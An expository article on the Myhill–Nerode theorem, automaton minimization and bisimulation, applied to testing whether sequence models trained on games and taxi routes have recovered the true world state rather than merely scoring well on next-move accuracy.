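# Myhill–Nerode Tests and Automata Learning for Judging Whether a Sequence Model Has Recovered the State of Its World

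## Automata, sequence models and the question of recovered state

A sequence model takes a string of symbols and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. The best-known ones learn from text, but researchers have also trained them on records of small worlds, such as the turns of taxis crossing a city or the moves of board games, because they can check every prediction against known rules. These records omit facts that determine what can legally happen next, such as which corner a taxi has reached or the colour of each disc in Othello. Together, these facts make up the state of the world.

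A model that predicts legal moves well may represent the underlying states, or it may have learned only regularities that serve nearly as well. The Myhill–Nerode theorem (1957) helps distinguish these cases because it gives the exact condition under which two histories lead to the same state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the theorem to build tests for sequence models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They point out that a model that had recovered a city's street network from lists of turns would yield a map without anyone surveying the city, and similar hopes motivate the use of sequence models on proteins and chemical data.

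### Strings, automata and a corridor

An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. In sequence models, the symbols are called tokens. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, possibly empty, and Σ* is the set of all strings over Σ. Cutting a string at any point gives a prefix, the part before the cut, and a suffix, the part after it. In a game or route, the prefix is the history so far and the suffix is a possible continuation. A language is a set of strings, such as all the legal move sequences of a game.

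A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states in which the current state and the next input symbol determine the next state. It is written W = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), where Q is the set of states, Σ is the alphabet, δ is the transition function that takes a state and a symbol to the next state, q₀ is the start state, and F is the set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if reading it from q₀ ends in a state in F. F can be chosen separately from the rest of the automaton. *Myhill, Church and Others* recounts that automata in John Myhill's notes had no accepting states, and that Myhill specified a language by naming a subset of the states alongside the machine. Combination locks and cash registers were among the real machines that came close to the idealization.

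Vafa and colleagues add a simplifying assumption that suits games and routes. Every state accepts except a single reject state, which has no way out. A string is then valid exactly when it never breaks a rule, so every prefix of a valid string is also valid. This isn't true of all automata. For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of zeros accepts 00 but rejects its prefix 0.

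A toy world makes all this concrete. Take a corridor of four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A walker starts in cell 1 and at each step moves one cell left (L) or right (R). Walking off either end is illegal. The automaton has five states, one for each cell and one for rejection:

| Current state | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| cell 1 (start) | reject | cell 2 |
| cell 2 | cell 1 | cell 3 |
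| cell 3 | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| cell 4 | cell 3 | reject |
| reject | reject | reject |

The string RRL takes the walker from cell 1 to cell 2, on to cell 3 and back to cell 2, so the automaton accepts it. The automaton rejects RLL, because its last move is illegal, and every longer string that begins with RLL, because an R after the illegal step does not bring the walker back into the corridor. Of the 1,024 possible strings of ten moves, 89 are legal. Each state also has its own language, the set of suffixes that the automaton accepts when it starts from that state. LLL belongs only to the language of cell 4.

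Illegal moves are the only thing that distinguishes one cell of the corridor from another. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar world, a line of n cells in which a move into a wall leaves the walker in place. Every string of Ls and Rs is possible from every cell there, so a list of possible strings would carry no information about position, and a model would need another training signal, such as the true position at every step.

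Much larger worlds can be described in the same way. In the navigation case, a state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and the moves are compass directions along streets. In Othello, where players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they enclose, a state is the position and colour of every disc and whose turn it is. In chess, a state is the arrangement of the pieces plus a few facts that the board does not show, such as whose turn it is and who may still castle.

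The number of states varies greatly between worlds. Vafa and colleagues use a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, which gives about 21 million ordered pairs of intersections. They also treat seating puzzles as automata. In these puzzles, several people must be assigned to a row of seats. Each token is a statement such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and the state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far have not ruled out.

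The choice of tokens also affects how many states the automaton needs. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) write a chess move as its starting square followed by its destination, so f1b5 becomes the two tokens f1 and b5. An automaton that reads these tokens one at a time needs extra states for when the player has picked a piece but not yet a destination.

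Some worlds have no finite automaton. If the corridor had no right-hand wall, the walker could be any distance from the left wall, and a finite set of states could not represent every distance. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the restriction to finite automata by describing a world only through a function W that gives the valid next actions after each sequence. For the four-cell corridor, W(RRR) = {L}, because the walker has reached the rightmost cell and can only move left.

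### What a sequence model computes

In the same notation, a sequence model is a function m from prefixes to probability distributions over the next token, where m(a | s) is the probability of token a after prefix s. Training runs the model on prefixes from the data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise the probability of the token that came next. If the data come from a walker who picks at random among the legal moves, an ideal model gives R probability 1 at the start, L and R probability ½ each after the prefix R, and L probability 1 after RRR. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities at each step, which for RRL is 1 × ½ × ½ = ¼.

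Such data contain no explicit reference to cells or to their number, which is four. The names L and R are arbitrary and could be replaced with 0 and 1. The Othello experiments have the same design. The network in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trains on game transcripts without any information about the board or the rules. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares start occupied), and the tokens don't indicate which squares are neighbours.

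A trained model rarely gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Vafa and colleagues therefore set an acceptance threshold ε and count a token as allowed only if its probability exceeds ε. The model accepts a suffix after a given prefix if each token of the suffix clears the threshold in its turn. Write Lᵐ(s) for the set of suffixes the model accepts after prefix s, and Lᵂ(q) for the language of state q in the true automaton. The model has recovered the world if

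Lᵐ(s) = Lᵂ(q) for every accepting state q and every prefix s that leads to q.

A model meets this definition if it accepts exactly the sequences that are valid in the true world, so allowing an impossible move and ruling out a possible one both count as errors. The definition does not depend on how the model arrives at its probabilities.

Most of the models in this line of research are transformers, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the computation as a running sum. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, one for each position in the string. Within a layer, the attention step moves information between positions: for the vector at a given position it computes weights over that position and the earlier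 ones, and adds in a weighted mix of what they hold. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both steps add their output to what was already there. With h for the vectors and k for the number of the layer, and leaving out some rescaling,

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ).

After the top layer, a last step converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities. The numbers in these vectors, called activations, change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes the Othello network as having eight layers, with a vector of 512 activations at each position.

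A transformer has no component reserved for the state. A recurrent network carries one vector forward and updates it at each token, much as an automaton moves from state to state. A transformer instead has the whole prefix available at every step and passes it through a fixed number of layers, typically far fewer than there are tokens, as Liu and colleagues note. In the corridor, it might keep track of the current position, or it might equally count the moves afresh at each step, since after any legal history the walker is in cell 1 + (number of Rs) − (number of Ls).

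Researchers look for a state inside the network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the world from the activations. For the corridor, they would run the trained model on many legal prefixes, record the activations at one layer, label each record with the walker's true cell, and fit a simple classifier to predict the label. High accuracy on prefixes not used for fitting means that the activations contain the cell in a form that a simple classifier can read. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity use a probe that separately assigns each of the 64 squares to one of thirteen classes (six piece types for each side, or empty).

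A probe can test only for states that someone has already thought of, because the experimenter has to supply the labels. The probe is also trained separately from the network, so its success shows a correlation but does not show that the network uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, regards this as a main limitation of the method.

### Agreement on traces, and the evidence for it

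Three devices can predict legal moves in the corridor. The first stores the current cell and updates it after each move. The second stores nothing and recounts the Rs and Ls at each step, allowing L when there are more Rs than Ls and R when there are fewer than three more Rs than Ls. The third is a table with 232 rows, each listing a legal prefix of up to ten moves and the moves permitted next. On walks of up to eleven moves, the three give identical answers and all have trace-level agreement with the corridor. A trace is the visible record of a run, so trace-level agreement means that model and world allow the same sequences, whatever happens inside either. Vafa and colleagues define recovery as trace-level agreement with no exceptions and no limit on length. The table does not meet this definition, but the other two devices both do, so it cannot distinguish storing the cell from recounting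 the moves.

Researchers disagree about whether agreement of this kind should be called a "world model". In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue that perfect accuracy is not enough. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and they find it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. Their definition requires a simple function, such as a linear one, from the network's internal state to a simplified picture of the world. It therefore helps to know what kind of evidence a test collects before interpreting its results.

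Sequence evidence comes from comparing a model's outputs with a world whose rules the tester already knows. The tester picks prefixes, checks which continuations the model allows, and grades them against the true automaton. This doesn't require looking inside the network, so the same test works on any architecture. In chess, Toshniwal and colleagues prompt the model with a game followed by the square of one piece and check whether the predicted destination is legal for that piece. They call this probing, but it is sequence evidence because they train no classifier and read only the model's output.

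Query evidence also comes from outside the network, but the tester does not start with an automaton. A learning algorithm uses membership queries to find out whether particular strings are acceptable, then builds an automaton that fits the answers. It checks this automaton with an equivalence query, which returns a counterexample if the automaton is wrong. The result is a state machine that describes the model. A researcher can compare it with the true world, or study it on its own where no one has written down the true rules.

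Internal evidence comes from the model's activations. Probes test whether the activations encode the walker's cell. Interventions provide more evidence because they also test whether the model uses that information. The experimenter changes the activations that seem to encode the cell and checks whether the predicted moves change to match.

Behavioral tests have limits that more of the same testing may not overcome. Barez and colleagues define behavioral study as the study of input–output pairs from a finite test set, but even the corridor has infinitely many legal strings. A deeper problem is that behavior underdetermines the mechanism that produced it, as Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers*. Suppose a model of the corridor allows a fourth R after RRR. The model may represent the corridor as having five cells, or it may represent the four cells correctly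 but have the wrong position for the walker. That single illegal R is consistent with both explanations, so an experimenter who wants to know which is true has reason to look at the activations.

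## Deciding which histories count as the same state

Before testing whether a model has recovered the states of a world, a tester has to decide what those states are. The rules alone do not settle this, because many automata can accept the same strings. One automaton for the corridor has a state for each cell. Another might also record whether the walker has ever reached cell 4. Both accept exactly the legal walks. A model that ignored the extra record would still predict every move correctly, so it would be unfair to penalize it for treating the two versions of cell 2 as the same state. Myhill and Nerode avoided this problem by defining states by the continuations they allow.

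### Histories with the same future

Fix a language, such as the set of all legal walks in the corridor. Two prefixes s and t are Nerode-equivalent if, for every suffix x (including the empty one),

sx is in the language exactly when tx is in the language.

In the corridor, R and RRL both bring the walker to cell 2, so they allow the same continuations and are equivalent. R and RR are not equivalent, because after RR the walker is in cell 3 and can move left twice, but after R the second move left hits the wall. LL is therefore a distinguishing suffix for R and RR, meaning a continuation that the automaton accepts after one prefix and rejects after the other. The illegal strings are all equivalent, since no continuation makes any of them legal.

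A single distinguishing suffix proves that two prefixes lead to different states. Equivalence is harder to establish because the prefixes must agree on every suffix, and there are infinitely many. In a Hankel matrix, which has a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, two prefixes are equivalent exactly when their rows are identical.

If two prefixes s and t are equivalent, then so are sa and ta for any symbol a. Otherwise, some suffix x would separate sa from ta, and the suffix ax would then separate s from t, contradicting their equivalence. Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, call this property right invariance. It lets classes of equivalent prefixes behave like states, because the current class and the next symbol are enough to determine the next class.

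### The theorem and its proof

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some DFA accepts a language if and only if Nerode equivalence sorts all strings into finitely many classes. The smallest such DFA, called the minimal DFA, has exactly one state for each class. It is unique up to isomorphism, meaning any two minimal DFAs for the language differ only in the names of their states.

The proof starts from a DFA with n states that accepts the language. If two prefixes lead to the same state, the DFA gives the same verdict on both after any shared suffix, so the prefixes are equivalent. Prefixes from different classes therefore lead to different states, so there are at most n classes.

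Conversely, if there are k classes, we can build a DFA whose states are those classes. It starts in the class of the empty string, and when it reads a symbol a, it moves from the class of s to the class of sa. Right invariance ensures that this move is the same for every choice of s within the class. A class is accepting if its members belong to the language; either all of them do or none do, because otherwise the empty suffix would separate them. After reading a string, the machine is in that string's class, so it accepts exactly the strings in the language. It has k states, and the previous paragraph showed that no DFA for the language has fewer.

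A counting argument shows that the k-state DFA is unique up to the names of its states. In any other k-state DFA for the same language, each of the k classes contains at least one string, which leads to some state, and strings from different classes never lead to the same state. Since there are only k states, each class must have exactly one. If the strings in the class of s lead to state q, then sa leads to δ(q, a), so δ(q, a) is the state for the class of sa. Matching classes to states therefore preserves the start state, the transitions and the accepting states, and the two machines differ only in their labels.

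The theorem also implies that no finite automaton describes the corridor without a right-hand wall. Moving n steps left is legal after n steps right but not after fewer, so each distance from the left-hand wall has its own class, and there are infinitely many classes. The definition of equivalence still applies, and the same construction gives a machine with infinitely many states.

Myhill and Nerode proved slightly different results. Nerode (1958), in *Linear automaton transformations*, worked with a more complicated kind of automaton, and Rabin and Scott simplified his theorem into the form above. Rabin and Scott also published Myhill's version, which allows extra symbols both before and after the strings being compared. Two strings x and y are equivalent in Myhill's sense if, for all strings z and w, zxw is in the language exactly when zyw is.

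Myhill's relation makes more distinctions than Nerode's because it treats a string as a stretch of moves that could begin anywhere. In the corridor, a stretch's class depends on how far left and right it goes from its starting point and where it ends relative to that point. Thirty combinations fit inside the four cells, and all the stretches that don't fit form one more class, making 31 classes against Nerode's five. For an automaton with r states, Rabin and Scott's proof allows up to r^r classes, or 3,125 for the corridor. Tests of sequence models use Nerode's version because the prefixes they feed to a model start at the beginning of a game or route.

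### Splitting states until nothing changes

A tester usually starts with an automaton written from the rules and needs to find which of its states are redundant. Edward Moore published a method for this in 1956. *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) describes it as repeatedly refining a partition of the states into blocks.

The method begins with two blocks, one for the accepting states and one for the rest. In each round it compares the states within every block. If some symbol sends two of them to different blocks, it separates them. It stops after a round in which nothing changes. On the corridor it runs as follows:

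| Round | Blocks | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {reject} | The four cells accept |
| 1 | {1}, {2, 3}, {4}, {reject} | L is illegal from cell 1, and R is illegal from cell 4 |
| 2 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {reject} | L leads from cell 2 to block {1}, but from cell 3 to block {2, 3} |
| 3 | no change | |

Cells 2 and 3 stay together in round 1 because both moves are legal from each. Of the four two-move sequences, LR and RL are legal from both cells. LL is legal only from cell 3 and RR only from cell 2, so either one distinguishes the cells. Vafa and colleagues build their tests on minimal separating suffixes of this kind, which they call the Myhill–Nerode boundary.

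After h rounds, two states share a block exactly when they accept the same suffixes of length h or less. This is true at the start, when the only such suffix is the empty one. It stays true after each round because two states agree on all suffixes of up to h + 1 symbols exactly when they agree on suffixes of up to h symbols and every symbol takes them to states that also agree on suffixes of up to h symbols.

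*A Congruence-based Perspective on Automata Minimization Algorithms* (2019) shows that, at every step, the blocks of states correspond to the blocks formed by grouping prefixes by their continuations. A tester who looks only at the next legal move therefore gets the same blocks as round 1, with cells 2 and 3 of the corridor merged.

The same procedure removes redundant states. The automaton that also records whether the walker has ever reached cell 4 has eight states, which are two versions each of cells 1, 2 and 3, plus cell 4 and the reject state. Refinement never separates the two versions of a cell, because the record doesn't affect which moves are legal. It ends with five blocks, and merging each block into a single state gives back the original automaton.

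With k symbols and n states, one round takes time proportional to kn, and in the worst case n − 2 rounds change something. Berstel and colleagues also describe a faster method by John Hopcroft, whose running time grows as kn log n. Both methods need a full list of the states. Listing them is practical for a corridor, but Othello and chess have far too many positions, so a tester has to reason from the rules about which positions are equivalent.

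### How long a distinguishing suffix needs to be

Refinement also limits how far a tester has to look ahead. For a DFA with n states, at least one accepting and at least one not, refinement starts with two blocks. Each round either adds at least one block or changes nothing. Once a round changes nothing, no later round will, because every round applies the same rule to the previous round's blocks. There can never be more than n blocks, so at most n − 2 rounds change anything. States that still share a block after those rounds accept the same suffixes of every length, so if two states accept different suffixes, some suffix of at most n − 2 symbols separates them.

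For the corridor, n is 5 and the bound is three moves, one more than necessary. Other worlds reach the bound, such as a prepaid meter that permits three steps and then no more. Its five states are three, two, one or no steps left, and reject. The shortest sequence that separates "three left" from "two left" is a run of three steps.

Berstel and colleagues give another example that amounts to the corridor with a stricter acceptance rule, under which a walk must stay inside and end in cell 1. Separating cell 4 from the reject state then takes the suffix LLL, because no shorter walk leads from cell 4 to cell 1. The cells and transitions are unchanged, but the new choice of accepting states changes the length of the longest suffix a tester needs.

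The suffix needed to tell two states apart can be long even in a simple world. In a corridor of 100 cells, cells 50 and 51 allow the same continuations of up to 49 moves, so the shortest suffix that distinguishes them is 50 moves in one direction.

The bound also helps when comparing two separate automata, such as the true one and one produced by a learning algorithm. Rabin and Scott showed that if automata with r and s states accept different languages, they disagree on some string shorter than r times s. Treating the two automata as one machine with r + s states lowers the maximum length needed to r + s − 2 symbols. For two automata with five states each, that is eight symbols, where Rabin and Scott's bound allows 24. *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014) checks equivalence by combining the automata in this way.

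### Same sequences, different choices

Moore's method shows that two states are equivalent by failing to separate them. A bisimulation proves equivalence directly. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) defines a bisimulation for deterministic automata as a set of pairs of states in which both states of each pair accept or neither does, and reading the same symbol from both states leads to a pair in the set. Two states are bisimilar if they form a pair in some bisimulation.

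For deterministic automata, two states are bisimilar exactly when they have the same language. Suppose a bisimulation contains the pair (p, q). Reading the same string from p and q leads to a pair in the bisimulation, so both runs accept or both reject, and the languages match. Conversely, take the set of all pairs of states with equal languages. The states in each pair agree on the empty suffix, and reading the same symbol from both leads to states with equal languages, by the argument that gave right invariance. The set is therefore a bisimulation.

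This reduces a claim about infinitely many suffixes to a finite check. Each of the eight states in the automaton that records visits to cell 4 is paired with the matching state of the plain corridor. Checking two moves for each pair, sixteen checks in all, proves that the extra record makes no difference to walks of any length.

The argument depends on determinism. Suppose a walker steps through a door (a) and then leaves by one of two exits (b or c). In one building, which process theorists write as a(b+c), the door opens into a single room with both exits. In another, written ab+ac, step a may lead into either of two rooms, one with only exit b and the other with only exit c. Both buildings allow the same sequences: the empty sequence, a, ab and ac.

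The buildings are still not bisimilar. When a step can have several outcomes, bisimilarity requires that each building can match every step of the other and arrive in a bisimilar state. If the walker in ab+ac enters the room with only exit b, the only possible match in a(b+c) is to enter the room with both exits. These two rooms are not bisimilar, because only the second has exit c.

An observer who can do more than write down sequences would notice the difference. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time*, imagines a machine with a switch for each action, which lets the observer block some actions and see when the machine gets stuck. If exit b is blocked, the walker in a(b+c) can always leave by c, but the walker in ab+ac is sometimes trapped. Van Glabbeek orders eleven definitions of sameness by how many distinctions they make, from trace equivalence, which compares only the sequences,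 to bisimilarity, which makes the most. Vaandrager (1991), in *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)*, gives a short proof that trace equivalence and bisimilarity coincide for deterministic systems, and notes that nearly all the definitions in between coincide with them too.

A sequence test applied to ab+ac would recover a deterministic automaton with one state after a, in which both b and c are possible. In Rabin and Scott's conversion of nondeterministic automata into deterministic ones, each state of the new automaton is a set of states of the old one. The state after a is the set containing both rooms, and it represents what someone who has seen only the history could know about the walker's location. A model can therefore recover the state in Nerode's sense without representing which room the walker is in.

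The seating puzzles have states of this kind, since each state is a set of arrangements rather than the single correct one. Three people can be seated in six arrangements, which form 63 non-empty sets, and no two of these sets are equivalent. For any two sets, some arrangement belongs to one but not the other. Two statements that place two of the people according to that arrangement also fix the third person's place, so they are consistent with the set that contains the arrangement and contradict the other set.

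The conversion can greatly increase the number of states. For the strings of a's and b's whose tenth symbol from the end is an a, a nondeterministic automaton needs only eleven states, because at each a it can branch to the possibility that exactly nine symbols remain. A deterministic one has to keep track of the last ten symbols and needs 1,024. Equivalence is also harder to decide for nondeterministic automata. *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (2024) lists language equivalence as solvable in polynomial time for deterministic automata. For nondeterministic ones it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

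### The states depend on what the sequences record

In Othello, Nerode's states can differ greatly from the ones a player would name. Vafa and colleagues treat each board as a state. Suppose Black won one finished game by 40 discs to 24 and White won another by 33 to 31. Neither game allows another move, so the only suffix either accepts is the empty one, and the two are Nerode-equivalent. The same is true of all finished games, so thousands of different boards count as a single state. This state still differs from the reject state, which does not accept even the empty suffix.

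Boards can also be equivalent one move earlier, when only one square is empty. If at least one player can legally fill that square, it is the only continuation. The tokens name squares but not players, so all boards with the same playable last square are equivalent, regardless of whose turn it is or the colours of the other 63 discs. Confusing these boards is therefore not an error under any test based on legal continuations.

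Chess has mismatches in the other direction. Two boards that look identical belong to different Nerode classes if castling is legal in only one of them.

Recording more information about each state can separate states that acceptance alone would merge. A Moore machine is an automaton in which every state has an output, such as a number or a picture. Acceptance is the special case with only two outputs, yes and no. Two states are equivalent if each suffix leads to the same output from both. Partition refinement works as before, except that it starts with one block for each output. *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* states the link with bisimulation for Moore machines.

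If each Othello state outputs its score, the two finished games above fall into different classes. Finished boards with equal scores but different patterns of discs stay in the same class, and separating them all requires outputting the whole board. No move is illegal in Liu and colleagues' line of cells, so legality alone puts every cell in one class. If the output is the position, each cell gets its own class.

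In the taxi data, the token format makes the destination part of the state, along with the current intersection. Each sequence gives the origin and the destination, then compass directions, then an end token that is legal only at the destination. If two taxis are at the same intersection but have different destinations, directions that take the first taxi to its destination, followed by the end token, are a valid continuation for that taxi but not for the other. The origin is not part of the state, because two taxis that started in different places are in the same state once they reach the same intersection with the same destination.

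Vafa and colleagues add a single end state for all finished rides to the roughly 21 million pairs of intersection and destination. Nerode equivalence requires this shared end state, which the description of Othello by boards lacks. If the sequences had left out the destinations and the end token, there would be at most 4,580 accepting states, one for each intersection.

Even the larger number is only an upper limit on the number of Nerode classes. Suppose two intersections each had a single exit, labelled east, that led to the same next intersection. A taxi bound for any other intersection would have the same continuations from either one, so partition refinement would merge the two states.

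## Why near-perfect next-move accuracy can hide a missing state

The simplest way to compare a model with a known world is to give the model a valid prefix and check whether the token it ranks highest is legal. The next-move test repeats this for many prefixes, and its score is the share of top predictions that are legal. Any legal move counts, even if the player in the original game chose a different one.

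Toshniwal and colleagues applied the test to chess in 2021. They took 1,000 prefixes of 51 to 100 moves from games outside the training data and added the starting square of the piece that moved next. A model trained on 15,000 games picked a legal destination 74.0% of the time, compared with 97.7% for one trained on 200,000 games.

*Emergent World Representations* adapted the test to Othello and ran it at every step of games held out from training. A network trained on random legal games had an error rate of 0.01%, one trained on championship games 5.17%, and an untrained one 93.29%. Memorization could not explain the low error rate, because another network, trained on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. But a network might not memorize its games and still track something much coarser than the board.

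### One legal move can be easy to find

The next-move test checks one prediction per prefix, and in some worlds a model can always predict a legal move from very little information. In the corridor, a walker can always step back to the cell it just left. A model that predicts R at the start and then always predicts the reverse of the last move therefore scores 100%, although it uses only that last move. In the report's terms, its top predictions are sound, but the model is far from complete because it never predicts two steps in the same direction.

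Toshniwal and colleagues also used a stricter measure. If a piece had five legal destinations, for example, they took the model's five highest-ranked tokens and counted how many were legal. The model that scored 97.7% on its top prediction scored 85.6% on this measure. They attribute the gap to the training data, which came from real games, where players move with a purpose and leave many legal moves unplayed. A low score on this measure can therefore reflect the habits of chess players as well as the model's errors about the board.

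Researchers studying formal languages have long used an even stricter test. After each character, the network must predict the full set of characters that could come next, and a string counts as correct only if every set is right. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) uses this test, following a practice that goes back to Jeffrey Elman's work in 1991.

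### Exact next-token prediction is equivalent to recovery

Testing single tokens has a sound theoretical basis. Vafa and colleagues say that a model satisfies exact next-token prediction if, after every valid prefix s and for every token a,

m(a | s) > ε exactly when sa is valid.

They prove that a model recovers the world if and only if it meets this condition. (They state the result with a threshold of zero, but the argument is the same for any fixed ε.)

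If the model has recovered the world, it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every valid prefix, because it accepts the same suffixes as the world there, including suffixes of a single token.

For the other direction, suppose that the model predicts next tokens exactly. Take a valid prefix s and a suffix x = a₁a₂…aₖ.

If x = a₁a₂… is legal after s, then s, sa₁, sa₁a₂ and so on are all valid prefixes. The model's predictions are exact after each of them, so every token of x clears the threshold and the model accepts x.

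If x is not legal after s, let aᵢ be its first illegal token. The string before aᵢ is a valid prefix, so the model's prediction there is also exact and aᵢ does not clear the threshold. The model therefore rejects x. It accepts exactly the legal suffixes after s, which is the definition of recovery.

The proof works only if the predictions are exact after every valid prefix. Suppose a model's only mistake is to allow one illegal token after some prefix t. The set of continuations it accepts is then wrong after t and after every shorter prefix of t, including the empty one, because each can be continued through t to the illegal token.

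Exact prediction is also hard to learn. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) considers a learner that receives valid strings and the full set of possible next symbols after every prefix. This is much more information than an ordinary sequence model gets, since a game transcript shows only the move played. Even so, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every regular language.

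### A model that ignores the board

The equivalence holds for exact prediction but doesn't cover a model that is right 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how large the gap between next-move accuracy and state recovery can be. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns of height n. Play continues after four in a row and ends when the board is full, after 7n moves. Each token is a column number, and a move is legal if that column has room. Disc colours never affect legality, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

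A model that gives each column probability 1/7, whatever the history, has no information about the board and accepts every string of column numbers.

Each column can hold anywhere from 0 to n discs, so there are (n + 1)⁷ states. In n⁷ of them no column is full, all seven moves are legal, and the model's predictions are exactly right. With n = 1000, the share of such states is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

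The model scores even higher if the tester samples one of its seven equally likely moves and checks only that one. Any given column is full in one state out of 1,001, so the move is legal about 99.9% of the time.

Yet the model has merged about 10²¹ states into one. No two of these states are Nerode-equivalent, because if a column has more room on one board than on another, a long enough run of discs in that column is legal only on the first. The model is complete, since it allows every legal move, but it is not sound, since it also allows illegal ones. The model that reverses its last step in the corridor fails in the opposite way.

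The high score depends on the tall columns. On an ordinary Connect-4 board with six rows, (6/7)⁷, or about 34%, of states have no full column, so the same model would do badly.

### The interior and the boundary

Tall columns help the model because two different boards can allow the same moves for a long time before any suffix separates them. Vafa and colleagues describe this with two sets of suffixes. For states p and q, the Myhill–Nerode interior is the set of suffixes accepted from both:

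Lᵂ(p) ∩ Lᵂ(q).

The Myhill–Nerode boundary is the set of suffixes that are accepted from p but not from q and have no shorter beginning with this property. So every suffix in the boundary stays in the interior until its last token. The order of the states matters, since swapping p and q gives the suffixes accepted from q but not from p.

In the corridor, take p to be cell 3 and q to be cell 2. The suffixes of up to four moves that are legal from cell 3 but not from cell 2 are:

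| Suffix | Path from cell 3 | First illegal move from cell 2 | In the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 2, 1 | second | yes |
| LLR | 2, 1, 2 | second | no, begins with LL |
| LLRL | 2, 1, 2, 1 | second | no, begins with LL |
| LLRR | 2, 1, 2, 3 | second | no, begins with LL |
| LRLL | 2, 3, 2, 1 | fourth | yes |
| RLLL | 4, 3, 2, 1 | fourth | yes |

For suffixes of up to four moves, the boundary is LL, LRLL and RLLL. It also contains longer suffixes, because the walker can go back and forth before taking the final two steps to the left. The interior contains 12 non-empty suffixes of up to four moves. These include both single moves, L and R, so a next-move test cannot distinguish the two cells.

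In cumulative Connect-4 the interior can be enormous. Suppose each column holds n = 1000 discs, and compare a game that opened in column 1 with one that opened in column 2. Every column on both boards has room for at least 999 more discs, so all 7⁹⁹⁹ possible sequences of 999 moves are legal on both. The shortest sequences that are legal on only one board are 1,000 moves in column 1 and 1,000 moves in column 2.

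Vafa and colleagues give an example on a smaller board, using two positions with the same legal next moves. The shortest suffix in the boundary has four moves and the longest has 30. The paper puts the number of 29-move suffixes in the interior at about 8.8 × 10²⁷, which must be a mistake, because seven columns allow only 7²⁹, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴, sequences of 29 moves. The example still shows that two different states can share a great many continuations. The paper's compression and distinction scores count errors at the boundary, so a large interior does not raise them.

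Trained networks also seem to favour groupings based on the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on a world much like the corridor, with up to five cells and a third token for staying put. With five cells, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time. That score alone means little, because staying put is always legal and a network that always predicted it would also score 100%.

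They then gave each cell a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few labelled sequences, and checked how the networks labelled new ones. Over many such rounds, the networks gave two different cells the same label more often when the cells had the same legal moves. In Othello, a network trained further to output the board often produced a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves. These experiments measure how a network adapts to a new task, so they don't prove that it confuses the same states when it predicts moves. They do suggest that networks tend to group together the states that a next-move test cannot separate.

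### Which prefixes the score averages over

The 99.3% for cumulative Connect-4 counts every state equally. Real tests usually take their prefixes from games, and some states come up in games far more often than others. The same model, on the same board of height 1,000, gets very different scores depending on how the tester picks the prefixes:

| Prefixes in the test | All seven moves legal | A random one of the seven legal |
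|---|---|---|
| every state counted equally | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| all positions in games of random legal moves | about 96% | about 98.5% |
| all positions in games that fill one column at a time | 14% | 57% |
| positions from the first 999 moves of any game | 100% | 100% |

In a random game the columns fill at similar rates, and the first one is typically full after about 6,700 of the 7,000 moves. Until then the model makes no errors. It would fail under the strict rule from formal-language research, because every complete game reaches a point where some columns are full and others are not. But it would get a perfect score even under that rule if the test games stopped after 999 moves.

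A test draws prefixes from some distribution D, and its error rate is the total probability that D gives to the prefixes where the model fails. A score of 99.9% means that these prefixes have a total probability of 0.1% under D, but there could be any number of them, and the model could do arbitrarily badly on them. Recovering the state requires correct predictions after every valid prefix, however unlikely it is under D.

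A model's measured accuracy can depend on the choice of prompts even when the positions stay the same. When Toshniwal and colleagues prompted their best-trained basic chess model with a movable piece other than the one the player had moved, the share of legal predictions fell from 97.7% to 91.9%. These pieces always had a legal move but often no sensible one, so the training games contained few similar examples.

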